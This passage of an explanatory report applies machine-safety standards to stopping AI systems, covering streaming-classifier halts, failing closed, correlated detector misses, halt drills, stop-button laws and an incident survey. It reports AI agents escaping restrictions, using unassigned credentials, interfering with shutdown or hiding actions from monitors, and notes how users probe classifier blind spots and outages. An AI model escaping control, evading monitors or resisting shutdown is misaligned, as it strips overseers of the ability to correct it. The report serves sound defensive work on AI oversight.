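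The FAA could be this specific because investigators had identified the fault and every aircraft of the type shared it. The FAA also took 20 months, whereas OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. Even a detailed list covers only known problems. In January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing, a fault unrelated to the software.

An AI company can publish restart conditions that others can check, even though it can't list every weakness in a model. After the September escape, OpenAI could have required the automatic shutdown to work in, say, 300 consecutive trials, set the number of hours its agents would spend attacking the new environment, and asked an outside team to confirm both results. If an agent had escaped during those hours, the count would have started over after the repair.

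## How reliable the interruption must be and how to test it

OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when an agent escaped its restrictions in September 2026. Anyone who relies on a stop needs to know how often it will fail. Machine designers set a target failure rate before they build the control system, and the target depends on how badly a failure could hurt someone.

### From the risk to a target

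IEC 62061 and ISO 13849-1 set reliability targets for the control systems that perform safety functions. IEC 62061 has three safety integrity levels (SIL), of which SIL 3 is the strictest. ISO 13849-1 has five performance levels, from a to e. The methods differ, but according to a note in IEC 62061, both are intended to achieve the same reduction in risk.

Under IEC 62061, the designer scores four aspects of the risk, which Pilz's *IEC 62061* lists:

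- **Severity** runs from 1, for an injury that needs first aid, to 4, for death or the loss of an eye or arm.
- **Exposure** runs from 1 to 5, depending on how often people enter the hazard zone and how long they stay.
- **Probability** of a hazardous event runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (very high).
- **Avoidance** scores 1 if a person can probably avoid the harm, 3 if they rarely can and 5 if they can't.

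The designer adds the scores for exposure, probability and avoidance, then looks up the total and the severity in a table. In Pilz's example, severity scores 3, which covers a lost finger. Exposure scores 4, as it would if someone reached in a few times a day for a few minutes. Probability and avoidance both score 5. The total is 14, and at severity 3 the safety function needs SIL 3.

Under ISO 13849-1, the required reliability depends on three yes-or-no questions: whether the injury would be serious and irreversible, whether exposure is frequent, and whether the person could avoid the harm. Exposure counts as infrequent only if it takes up no more than a twentieth of the operating time and occurs no more than once every 15 minutes, according to a 2022 guide from ZVEI, Germany's electrical industry association. Feeding a press by hand rates worst on all three questions, so the light curtain's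 stop needs level e.

Each level allows a certain rate of dangerous failures, which are those that leave people unprotected. Pilz gives these bands for the 2021 edition of IEC 62061. The International Electrotechnical Commission has since amended that edition twice, most recently in March 2026. The last column follows ZVEI's comparison of the two standards.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure every | Performance level |
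|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years | c |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | d |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | e |

If a person in crisis talks to a chatbot for more than ten minutes every evening, severity is 4 and exposure is 5. One assessor might think a harmful reply unlikely (2) and the harm hard to avoid (3), which, added to exposure, makes 10. Another might choose 4 and 5, which makes 14. The introduction to ISO 13849-1 (ISO, 2023) acknowledges that such estimates will vary because the criteria are subjective. Machine designers can at least compare their scores with decades of accidents on similar machines. The coding agent gets no score, because the severity scale covers only injuries. The four questions are still a reasonable way to decide which of a provider's stops deserves the most work.

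### One service, two failure rates

Suppose a chat service sends a million replies an hour. One in 100,000 would be hazardous if nothing stopped it, which makes ten an hour, and the classifier misses 1% of those. The service then releases

1,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.01 = 0.1

hazardous replies an hour, or one every ten hours. This is 10,000 times the highest rate that SIL 1 allows.

Suppose 100,000 people are using the service at any moment. Dividing by the number of sessions gives 10⁻⁶ misses per session-hour, just inside the SIL 1 band, although the classifier and the replies are unchanged. If the provider also counted 100,000 people who had left the chat open in a browser tab, the figure would halve and fall in the SIL 2 band.

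Dividing by sessions has some basis, since a factory with a thousand presses rates the stop on each press separately. But a failed stop endangers whoever is at that press, while someone who gets dangerous instructions from a chatbot may use them on other people. For those people, the total number of dangerous instructions the service releases matters more than the rate per session.

Neither figure supports a claim to a SIL, though. The bands apply to random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks after years of use. Pilz lists two further requirements for every part of the system, a suitable architecture and measures against systematic faults, which are design mistakes that recur whenever the same conditions do. Software failures are systematic, as ZVEI's guide explains, so a rate of wear doesn't describe them. For example, a classifier that misses a passage once will normally miss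 it again. The definition of "failure" in the 2010 edition of ISO 12100 does not apply to items consisting only of software.

The miss rate also depends on who is sending requests, whereas a relay wears out at the same speed whoever works at the press. Suppose one user finds a kind of request for which the model complies and the classifier misses half the replies, and sends 100 such requests an hour. The service would then release 50 more hazardous replies an hour, 500 times its previous total, with no change to the classifier. A provider can and should publish a miss rate for a named set of test texts, but calling it a SIL would wrongly suggest that the rate is stable.

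### Detector, decision logic and halt

Designers divide a safety function into subsystems, and both the individual subsystems and the whole chain must reach the required level. For a streamed reply, the subsystems are a detector that scores the text, decision logic that turns the scores into a verdict, and a halt that ends generation and blocks release.

If the detector misses 1% of hazardous replies, the decision logic mishandles one in 100,000, and the halt fails once in 10,000 attempts, then the whole chain fails about 1.01% of the time. Almost all of that comes from the detector, so improving the other two would barely lower the total.

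This is worth doing because a broken halt lets every hazardous reply through. In the service above, the detector misses 2.4 of the 240 hazardous replies a day. If the halt stopped working for one day, all 240 would get out, as many as the detector misses in 100 days. In Anthropic's prototype, the fault that let text out after a correct flag was a failure of the halt.

The decision logic is also the easiest part to test. For HaloGuard 2.0's rule, with its thresholds of 0.975 for one token and 0.70 for two in a row, a tester can write down what should happen in each case:

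| Scores received | Correct result |
|---|---|
| 0.974 between two low scores | Continue |
| 0.975 | Stop |
| 0.70, 0.70 | Stop |
| 0.70, 0.69, 0.70 | Continue |
| 0.70, then no score, then 0.70 | Hold the text until the missing score arrives |
| 0.70, delivered twice for the same token | Continue |

The last two rows matter because one program sends scores to another. The 2025 draft of ISO 12100 lists inserted, deleted, repeated or out-of-order data among the causes of hazardous machine behaviour. A program can run thousands of these cases in seconds. Because the rule contains nothing learned from data, a passing result applies to a reply about poison as much as to one about gardening.

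If testers trigger the halt 300 times and it works every time, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time under the same conditions. Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour with the same confidence would take about 300,000 hours without a failure. That is 34 years for one copy of the halt, or twelve and a half days for a thousand copies running at once. Running copies in parallel works for hardware that breaks at random, but it is much weaker evidence for software, because copies of one program share every bug and could all fail at once.

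No such list of cases exists for the detector. It has to handle anything a model can write, and the test set always covers only a small part of that.

### When the check itself fails

A classifier can crash, lose its connection or take too long. The result may be what ISO's 2010 edition calls a "failure to danger", which is any malfunction in the machine or its power supply that increases the risk. IBF Solutions reports that the drafts of the new edition delete the term, but they keep the rules that guard against such failures. A machine may not run while its sensor's detection is interrupted, except during muting, when the safety controls automatically and temporarily suspend detection. ISO also prefers stops that work by removing voltage, so that a cut wire has the same effect as a stop command.

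In a chat service, the developer makes the equivalent choice when writing the release rule. If the service releases text unless the classifier flags it, a classifier crash lets everything through, which engineers call failing open. If the service releases only text that the classifier has passed, a crash holds everything back, and the system fails closed. A demonstration with a working classifier won't reveal the difference. Azure's blocking mode, as Microsoft described it in 2024, fails open.

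IEC 62061 gives a system credit for failing closed through the "safe failure fraction", the share of failures that either leave the system safe or are detected by its own diagnostics. For a system with no backup, Pilz's table allows SIL 2 if the share is at least 90%, SIL 1 if it is at least 60%, and no SIL below that unless the parts are well tried. A provider could apply the same measure to its incident log by counting how many of its last hundred failures held text back or set off an alarm.

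#### The price of failing closed

Judged only by the number of replies affected, failing open looks sensible. Suppose the classifier is down 0.1% of the time, or 43 minutes a month. In the service with a million replies an hour, failing open would release about seven more hazardous replies a month, on top of the 72 that the classifier already misses. Failing closed would hold back 720,000 replies, nearly all of them harmless.

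But the calculation assumes that hazardous requests arrive at the same rate during an outage. Someone who wants dangerous instructions can keep trying until the classifier is down, or look for requests that make it time out. Where the worst outcome is mass injury, the provider should fail closed and make outages rarer. It can also prepare a backup, such as a simpler classifier that runs on separate machines and can be stricter for the 43 minutes it is in use.

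Timeouts are more frequent than crashes and easier to deal with. If one check in a thousand takes too long and a reply needs 16 checks, about 1.6% of replies will have at least one timeout, or 16,000 an hour. That is too many to end. If the service holds the text and repeats the check once, and the delays are independent, only about 16 replies an hour will have a check that times out twice. Repeating a check doesn't give the model a second attempt, as regenerating a stopped reply would. But if the classifier is slow because it is overloaded, repeating checks adds to the load.

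Failing closed does less harm with an agent, where a delete command can usually wait, than in the crisis conversation, where holding the text leaves the user with no reply. The service must therefore be able to send its prepared message without relying on the classifier.

None of this helps when the classifier is running but its scores are wrong. If an update loads the wrong file and every passage scores 0.02, the service still receives each score on time and releases every chunk.

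### Two detectors with the same blind spot

Adding a second detector can reduce the number of hazardous replies missed. If each detector misses 5% of hazardous replies and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them.

Machine designers distrust this sum. Two valves from the same faulty batch can stick together, and one lightning strike can destroy two sensors. ISO calls these common cause failures. A standard way to allow for them is to assume that a share β of each detector's misses has a cause that affects both. If each detector misses a share *p* of hazardous replies, the pair misses roughly

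β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

If *p* is 5% and β is 20%, this is 1% + 0.16%, or about 1.2%, nearly five times the figure for independent misses.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two detectors miss | Three detectors miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| A tenth | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| A fifth | 1.16% | 1.01% |
| Half | 2.56% | 2.50% |

The table assumes that a common cause affects all the detectors. With even a small overlap, a third detector adds almost nothing, so a provider gains more by making two detectors different than by adding a third.

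Classifiers share many causes of failure. Developers may build two of them from the same base model, train them on the same public datasets, or have one language model label the examples for both. If those examples are nearly all in English, both classifiers may miss a harmful reply in Welsh.

Evidence from 2025 suggests that choosing models from different companies is not enough to make their errors independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared several hundred models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when their makers and architectures differed. This makes independence a poor starting assumption for guards, but it doesn't give a value of β for them, because the study tested general models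 on test questions.

ISO recommends using different designs or technologies so that a single cause is less likely to disable both safeguards. ZVEI goes further and advises against pairing complex components of similar design, because designers often can't show that either one is suitable. Cunningham and colleagues followed this principle when they paired a probe with a classifier that reads text. For an agent, the second safeguard could instead be a rule that blocks every delete command, which shares no training data with the first safeguard because it isn't trained.

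A provider can measure the overlap by running both detectors on the same marked replies. Suppose each misses 500 out of 10,000. If the misses were independent, about 25 replies would get past both. If 116 do, that suggests a β of about a fifth. A determined user would look for replies like those 116, so the rate at which both detectors miss could be much higher against such a user.

The rest of the chain needs the same scrutiny. A company may have two ways of halting an agent, one that blocks tool calls and one that revokes credentials. If both depend on the same halt record, a fault in that record disables both.

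### What standards say about AI in safety functions

Machine builders have also started to use AI in sensors, so the standards bodies face a version of the classifier problem, which so far they have mostly described rather than solved.

IEC 62061 leaves the design of complex programmable electronics to the more general IEC 61508, and counts even a microcontroller board as complex. The European report on machine learning in machinery excludes AI that performs safety functions and, according to the AI Standards Hub, machine learning designed to act beyond specified limits, where the effects could be unpredictable.

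The 2025 draft of ISO 12100 comes closest to the subject. Its section on control systems lists causes of hazardous behaviour, including "unintended self-evolving behaviour of AI", with the example of false-negative or false-positive rates that exceed an acceptable limit. A false negative is a miss, so the draft covers detectors that are dangerous even though no part of them has broken. It gives no figure for the limit. "Self-evolving" is also an odd term here, because a classifier that never changes after training can miss too much from the start. Another entry, systematic failures where AI and people interact, would cover an alert that staff misread.

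The third draft still refers to self-evolving behaviour, according to Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3 / DIS ballot initiated 20.07.2026* (2026). SFS (2026), the Finnish standards body, published a scope for consultation that mentions only "generic measures" on AI.

For more detail on AI, the 2025 draft refers designers to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety. The report sorts AI technology into three classes. In the first, existing safety standards are enough to develop and review the system. In the second, those standards fall short, but engineers can identify other methods to fill the gap. In the third, no known set of methods is sufficient. A classifier for harmful text belongs in the second class at best, because nobody can specify in advance everything it must recognise. As a technical report, TR 5469 contains no requirements. ISO and IEC have been working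 on a specification that would set them, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was still in draft in 2025.

A provider therefore can't rely solely on buying a streaming classifier certified to a SIL. It can build the decision logic and the halt to conventional standards, and keep testing the classifier for as long as the service runs.

### A test plan

Testers need a written statement of what the stop should do. ZVEI calls the safety requirements specification the most important document in the process, because any error in it carries over into everything built from it. Adapted from ZVEI's list of contents, a specification for a streamed reply might begin like this:

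| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | One token scores at least 0.975, or two in a row score at least 0.70 |
| Response | Discard the buffer and send the prepared message |
| Response time | 0.25 seconds |
| Expected frequency | About ten genuine triggers an hour |
| If the check is unavailable | Hold the text, repeat the check once, then end the reply |
| Fault detection | One known harmful test reply every minute |

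The people who built the stop shouldn't also approve it. According to ZVEI, IEC 62061 requires validation by an independent person at all three levels, and a colleague from the same project does not qualify.

#### Timed halt drills

A test should measure stopping time from the trigger until the last output reaches its destination. That output is the last token to reach the reader's device for a chatbot, or the last tool call the outside system receives for an agent. A dashboard turning red after 0.1 seconds is not evidence that output has stopped arriving.

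Testers should judge a halt by its slowest result, as designers do when they measure a press's stopping time. A halt that takes 0.2 seconds in 99 drills and three seconds in the hundredth fails a limit of 0.25 seconds. Testers should also run drills under bad conditions, such as peak traffic, a software update in progress, and an offline control service. For agents, they should check the state the halt leaves behind, because a fast stop that loses track of a payment is also a failure.

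The emergency stop needs separate drills because months may pass without anyone using it. For rarely used machine functions, ZVEI describes "forced dynamisation", which means operating the function at least once a year. A year is far too long for software that changes every week. A company could press the real button once a month on a small part of its fleet, sometimes at night and without warning the staff on call, to also measure how long they take to respond.

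#### Known test inputs in live traffic

The provider can detect a classifier that is running but giving wrong results by feeding it text that it should stop. ISO's draft calls for periodic checks that reveal a fault before the safety function is next needed. If there are ten hazardous replies an hour, that leaves an average of six minutes to find the fault.

The table assumes that the classifier stops detecting anything at a random moment and that the next test reveals it at once.

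| Time between tests | Hazardous replies released before discovery, on average |
|---|---|
| One minute | 0.08 |
| One hour | 5 |
| One day | 120 |
| One week | 840 |

The model will usually refuse to write harmful text on request, so testers should insert a stored harmful reply at the point where the model's tokens normally enter the chain. The reply should then pass through the same classifier, buffer and halt as any other, in a conversation that belongs to the provider and that no one outside reads. Developers must keep the stored replies out of the training data, or the classifier may learn to recognise the test.

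A single test reply can reveal a complete failure, but detecting a gradual decline takes more. If a healthy classifier misses 1% of the test replies, it will miss about three in a round of 300. The provider could set an alarm to go off at eight misses. A healthy classifier would trigger it about once in a hundred rounds, while one whose miss rate had risen to 5% would trigger it about 98% of the time. Fixed test replies won't reveal new ways past the safeguards, so the provider also needs to pay people to look for them.

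#### Repeating the tests after an update

ISO's draft requires manufacturers to validate any remote software update that can affect safety. For a chat service, that includes updates to the model as well as the classifier. Suppose the provider releases a model that generates 160 tokens a second instead of 80 and leaves the safeguards unchanged. With the earlier figures of 0.25 seconds for checking and 30 tokens for recognition, the hold-back buffer now has to contain 160 × 0.25 + 30 = 70 tokens. If it still holds 50 and releases text on a fixed schedule, 20 tokens of a harmful passage will reach the reader.

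Other changes can do similar damage. A new model may divide text into tokens differently, so 50 tokens cover fewer words. A probe trained on the old model's activations may be useless on the new one. A new instruction to the model can change its style enough to affect the classifier's scores. The provider should therefore repeat the drills and the test replies after any change to the model or its instructions, not only after changes by the safety team.

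A chat service can run a new combination of model and classifier in the background on live traffic, as Anthropic did with its final classifier system, and compare its verdicts with the old one's before giving it control. IBF Solutions reports that the drafts of ISO 12100 add the safety software's version and settings to the markings a machine must carry. A chat service can similarly store the versions of the model and classifier, the threshold and the buffer size with each stopped reply. If a test that passed in May fails in June, staff can then see what changed.

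## Who may stop the system, unused stops and disabled guards

In a drill, a tester presses the stop because the plan calls for it, but in an emergency, the person who notices the danger may not be authorized to stop the system, or may be authorized but hesitate. Someone may also have disabled a safeguard months earlier because it slowed the work.

### Who is allowed to press the button

Anyone within reach of an escalator's stop button may press it. At a chemical plant, an abrupt shutdown can itself cause a chemical release, so US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators, even though another worker may be the first to notice something wrong. Perez explains that after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one.

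The first person to notice an agent's mistake may be unable to stop the agent. With a billing agent, that person is probably a customer, who has no access to the company's dashboard. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. For equipment like this, Perez proposes a legal duty to fit a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use.

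An agent that exists only as software needs some check on who is giving the order. Perez cites a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. But a login screen would break the rule that a single action must be enough to stop the system. A company can meet both requirements by having staff sign in at the start of their shift, so that the button then needs only one press.

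Far more people can safely be allowed to stop an agent than to reset it. If stopping leaves the system in a safe state, a mistaken stop wastes little more than time. A customer could have a button that halts the agent's work only on their own account. If several customers pressed theirs within a few minutes, the system could page someone with the authority to stop the whole fleet.

### What the law requires

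Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, education, law enforcement and credit. A general chatbot or a coding agent at a car rental company usually falls outside this category.

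The company that makes the system must build in the stop. The company that uses it must assign someone to oversee it, and must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Public authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but the Act gives them no power over the stop button.

This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that, the EU published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed it because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley.

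The EU's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), follows the same principles on emergency stops and resets as the ISO standards. It also covers control systems with self-evolving behaviour, such as those that keep learning in use. These systems must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times.

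The 2026 amendment removed machinery from most of the AI Act's direct high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online guide to the change, explains that the European Commission must instead write those requirements into the Machinery Regulation. They include the section of the AI Act that contains Article 14, so the stop button should reappear in the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

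#### The American bill

The United States has no federal law that requires AI systems to have a stop. Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill that would require one, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July 2026. Congress had not passed it when Perez completed the survey in October. The bill would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and used more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop it. These companies would have to be able to stop the model generating output, end all users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

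After certain incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use any of these measures. The incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and a system hiding its actions from a monitor. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, which government staff would then verify. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Violating the emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day.

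ISO's emergency stop is meant to avert hazards as well as reduce existing ones. The bill lets the Secretary use its emergency power only after determining that an incident "has occurred". Some of the listed incidents would happen before anyone got hurt, so the Secretary could issue an order before an injury, but a credible warning alone would not be enough.

The bill might also miss the systems that OpenAI struggled to stop in 2026. Its thresholds depend on revenue from technology that a company offers to others, which arguably leaves out an unreleased research model. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing in a controlled environment, and lawyers could dispute whether a test is still in a controlled environment once the agents have reached the internet.

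#### Forty sets of rules

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Of the seven with binding requirements about stopping, only three apply to a running AI system: the EU's AI Act, an older Korean law and a Vietnamese one. The others mostly concern suspending a service or the right to use it. Under California's AI Transparency Act, for example, a provider that discovers a customer has removed the system's ability to label AI-generated content must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

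Under the Korean law, the head of any central government agency can ask a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the central government and no agency has the job of using it. Most of the other rules let the company decide whether the danger is serious enough.

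The survey excludes laws about existing activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, so it understates what governments can do. The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June was an export-control measure. A government in a hurry will probably use whatever law is available, but a company can't prepare well for an order when it doesn't know who might issue it or on what grounds.

Twelve US states have passed laws that require operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but none requires the operator to end the conversation. The PAUSE Act, a California bill that did not pass, would have required a chatbot to stop replying after a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had read the exchange and decided what to do. It would also have barred operators from describing the pause as a punishment. The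 bill's value would have depended on how quickly a moderator responded, because until then the user would have had no one to talk to.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

To find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, read the reports on 1,400 incidents. Each answered the same questions, which Perez had set beforehand, without access to the other's answers. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

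| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Its owner withdrew or suspended it | 76 |
| A government agency or executive order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |
| Nothing | 972 |

About 80% of the incidents had no stop. The technical cut-off, which is what most people mean by a kill switch, was the rarest of the five kinds of stop.

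The 80% figure doesn't measure how often a stop would have helped. A withdrawal after the harm was complete counts as no stop. For example, a security robot in a shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The incident is among the 972, even though the mall took its robots out of service within days. The database also consists of things that went wrong, so an agent that someone halted in time may not appear in it.

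#### What was missing

In 340 of the 972 cases, a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but people lacked either the legal authority to use an existing means or the technology itself. Perez found no case in which a stop was impossible even in principle, but the category of missing technology includes things nobody had yet invented. For example, a 2016 crash in which a Tesla's cameras failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky counts as a case where a stop was possible.

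| Cases where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Systems acting over several steps with little supervision | 5 | 30 |

The first row depends heavily on how Perez classified deepfakes and similar material. Under a rule set in advance, these cases counted as lacking legal authority, although there is also no reliable way to screen for such material. Claude cited the rule in its reasoning for 331 of the 506 cases. The rule settled a disagreement between the models in 78 cases, and if those had counted as technical, the legal share would have fallen from 80% to 68%.

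The last row is the most relevant to agents, but it contains only 35 cases. Technology was missing in 30 of them, of which 23 involved vehicles or robots and six involved software agents. The row supports the general point that autonomous systems often lack a working stop, but shows little about agents that send emails or edit databases.

The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. They also made some of the same mistakes. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed five. Unused stops were particularly hard to tell from missing ones, and Perez counted the doubtful cases as unused. The count of 340 unused stops is therefore probably too high, but the error would have to be very large for unused stops to be rare.

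### Stops that nobody used

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His clothing caught in the steps, and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes people walked past, and two briefly tried to pull him free, but nobody pressed the marked stop button beside him. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later, as Perez recounts.

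The escalator's stop button was close, needed one push, and could be used by anyone, so it met nearly every requirement a designer could set. But people who have never thought about the button are unlikely to look for it while a man is choking in front of them. Afterwards the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One quick response doesn't prove that the campaign worked, since publicity about the death may have had the same effect.

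Trained people also leave stops unused. Airline rules require pilots to abandon a landing, climb away and try again if the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly aligned as it nears the runway. Pilots do so in only about 3% of these unstable approaches, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. They know the rule and are able to follow it, but most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing, so pilots learn from experience that carrying on works. The airline industry has responded with automatic warnings that are hard to ignore.

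The OpenAI staff who decided on 27 June to let their evaluation continue were in a similar position. They had a warning, but they also had work they wanted to finish. A company can make this decision easier by giving staff a rule beforehand. A rule to stop an agent as soon as it uses a credential nobody gave it leaves much less to argue about than a rule to stop it when the risk seems serious.

Whoever presses the stop also needs to know that it worked. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen people, including children, climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers. Someone who presses a stop on a dashboard and sees nothing change may start closing programs and deleting accounts at random. The control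 should confirm at once that it received the command, then show which agents have stopped and which have not.

### Stops used without cause

Making a stop easy to find and use also makes it easier to misuse. An escalator that stops suddenly can throw its riders forward. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicize its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and injure people. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled her. One English rail operator recorded 219 malicious uses of the passenger alarm in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

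Hiding the button prevents some of these stops but also delays rescues. It is better to make needless stops less harmful. Washington's escalators slowed gently over up to five feet for ordinary halts. On trains, an alarm pulled between stations now alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform, where passengers can get off safely.

Stopping an agent by mistake does little harm if the stop leaves no half-finished payments and a restart takes minutes. Mistakenly halting twenty billing agents, for example, would delay some invoices. The company can log who pressed the button and deal with anyone who does it maliciously, without blaming staff for honest mistakes.

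### Guards that get in the way

People also disable safeguards on purpose. Under ISO 12100, designers should make guards and protective devices interfere as little as possible with the work, so that people have less reason to defeat them. If an operator has to clear a jam thirty times a shift and wait each time for a door to unlock, he may well tape over the door's sensor. The tape stays on after the jam is cleared, and the next operator may not know about it.

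In 2006 HVBG, a forerunner of DGUV, surveyed German metalworking firms and estimated that people had bypassed about 37% of protective devices, permanently or occasionally. The survey is old, but individual carelessness is a poor explanation for a rate that high. Such widespread bypassing is foreseeable misuse in ISO's sense, so a guard that makes a job much slower is partly a design fault.

Coding agents have the same problem with approvals. Suppose an agent asks a developer to approve every command, 200 times a day. After a week he will approve them without reading, or turn on automatic approval. A command that deletes important data will then go through with the rest. If the agent asks only before commands that destroy data or reach a live system, perhaps three times a day, he is more likely to read each request.

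#### Ten right and 500 wrong

For a chatbot, the interference comes mostly from false alarms. Take the service that sends a million replies an hour, of which ten are hazardous. Suppose its classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly stops 0.05% of the harmless ones. In an hour it makes

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 correct halts

and

999,990 × 0.0005 ≈ 500 wrongful ones.

Only about one halt in 51 is correct, even though the classifier rarely makes a mistake on any given reply. If *h* is the share of replies that are hazardous, *d* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of halts that are correct is

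*hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

Because *h* is only 0.00001, the false-alarm rate has to be extremely low before most halts are correct.

| False-alarm rate | Wrongful halts an hour | Share of halts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 1.9% |
| 0.005% | 50 | 17% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

The classifier is useful even though few of its halts are correct. Without it, ten hazardous replies would reach readers every hour instead of one every ten hours. But the false halts affect how people treat the alarms, because a reviewer who dismissed every halt as a mistake would be right 98% of the time.

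Something similar happened at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014. The operators blamed high-pressure alarms on a familiar problem with condensed water. The cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers. A reviewer who has seen fifty harmless chemistry questions in a row is likely to make the same mistake if the next one is harmful.

#### The pressure to loosen the classifier

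Every wrongful halt frustrates a user, and some of these users complain or cancel. A hazardous reply that gets through usually leads to no complaint, because the person who asked for it is satisfied. A manager who judges the classifier by user complaints will therefore want to loosen it.

Suppose the provider raises the threshold, so that false alarms fall to 0.025% but the classifier catches only 95% of hazardous replies. Wrongful halts drop from 500 an hour to 250, which everyone in customer support notices. Hazardous replies that get through rise from 2.4 a day to 12, but nobody notices the increase unless the provider regularly sends known harmful test replies through the system.

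Anyone proposing a looser setting should therefore have to present both numbers, and someone who isn't responsible for complaints or sales should decide. A second, more accurate check or a handover to a weaker model also reduces the pressure to loosen the setting, because each false alarm then disrupts the user less.

### Muting

Machine designers are allowed to let work through a safeguard by automatically suspending detection while it isn't needed. On some presses, the control system ignores the light curtain while the ram is rising, because an opening gap can't crush a hand. The operator can take out the finished part sooner, and detection returns before the ram comes down. Where loaded pallets pass through a light curtain, the system suspends detection only after sensors detect something with a pallet's size and position, so a person who walks into the curtain still stops the machine.

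Unlike tape over a sensor, muting ends automatically. An agent program could mute its approval check in the same way. The agent could delete anything without approval while it works on a disposable copy of a database, and the check would resume automatically when it connects to the live one. The program should require two independent signs that the database is a copy, such as its network address and the type of credential in use, because a single wrong entry in a settings file could otherwise expose the live records to unapproved deletion.

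Few moments in a chatbot conversation are as clearly safe as when a press's ram is rising. A provider can skip the classifier for messages that its own staff wrote, but it can't assume that a conversation about gardening will stay harmless, since the user may ask about pesticides next.

### Exemptions for trusted users

Some users get far more false alarms than others. A user who sends 20 messages a day, at the average false-alarm rate of 0.05%, will see a wrongful halt about once every 100 days. A toxicologist who sends as many messages, but whose questions trigger the classifier 5% of the time, will see about one a day. She has a strong reason to move to a service with weaker safeguards, but loosening the classifier for everyone would be a poor way to keep her.

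The provider could instead exempt people like her after checking who they are and what they do. Suppose 1% of users account for 300 of the 500 wrongful halts an hour. Exempting them removes more wrongful halts than the looser threshold did. If they also send 1% of the hazardous requests, the hazardous replies that get through rise from 0.1 an hour to about 0.2, compared with 0.5 under the looser threshold.

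| Policy | Wrongful halts an hour | Hazardous replies released an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Original threshold for everyone | 500 | 0.1 |
| Looser threshold for everyone | 250 | 0.5 |
| Original threshold, with 1% of users exempt | 200 | 0.2 |

The advantage depends on who gets the exemption. People who want dangerous instructions have the most to gain from applying for one, or from stealing an exempt user's password. If exempt accounts sent more than about 4% of the hazardous requests, the exemption would release more hazardous replies than the looser threshold. But some replies that would be hazardous if given to a stranger are ordinary working material for a toxicologist, so counting them all as failures overstates the harm.

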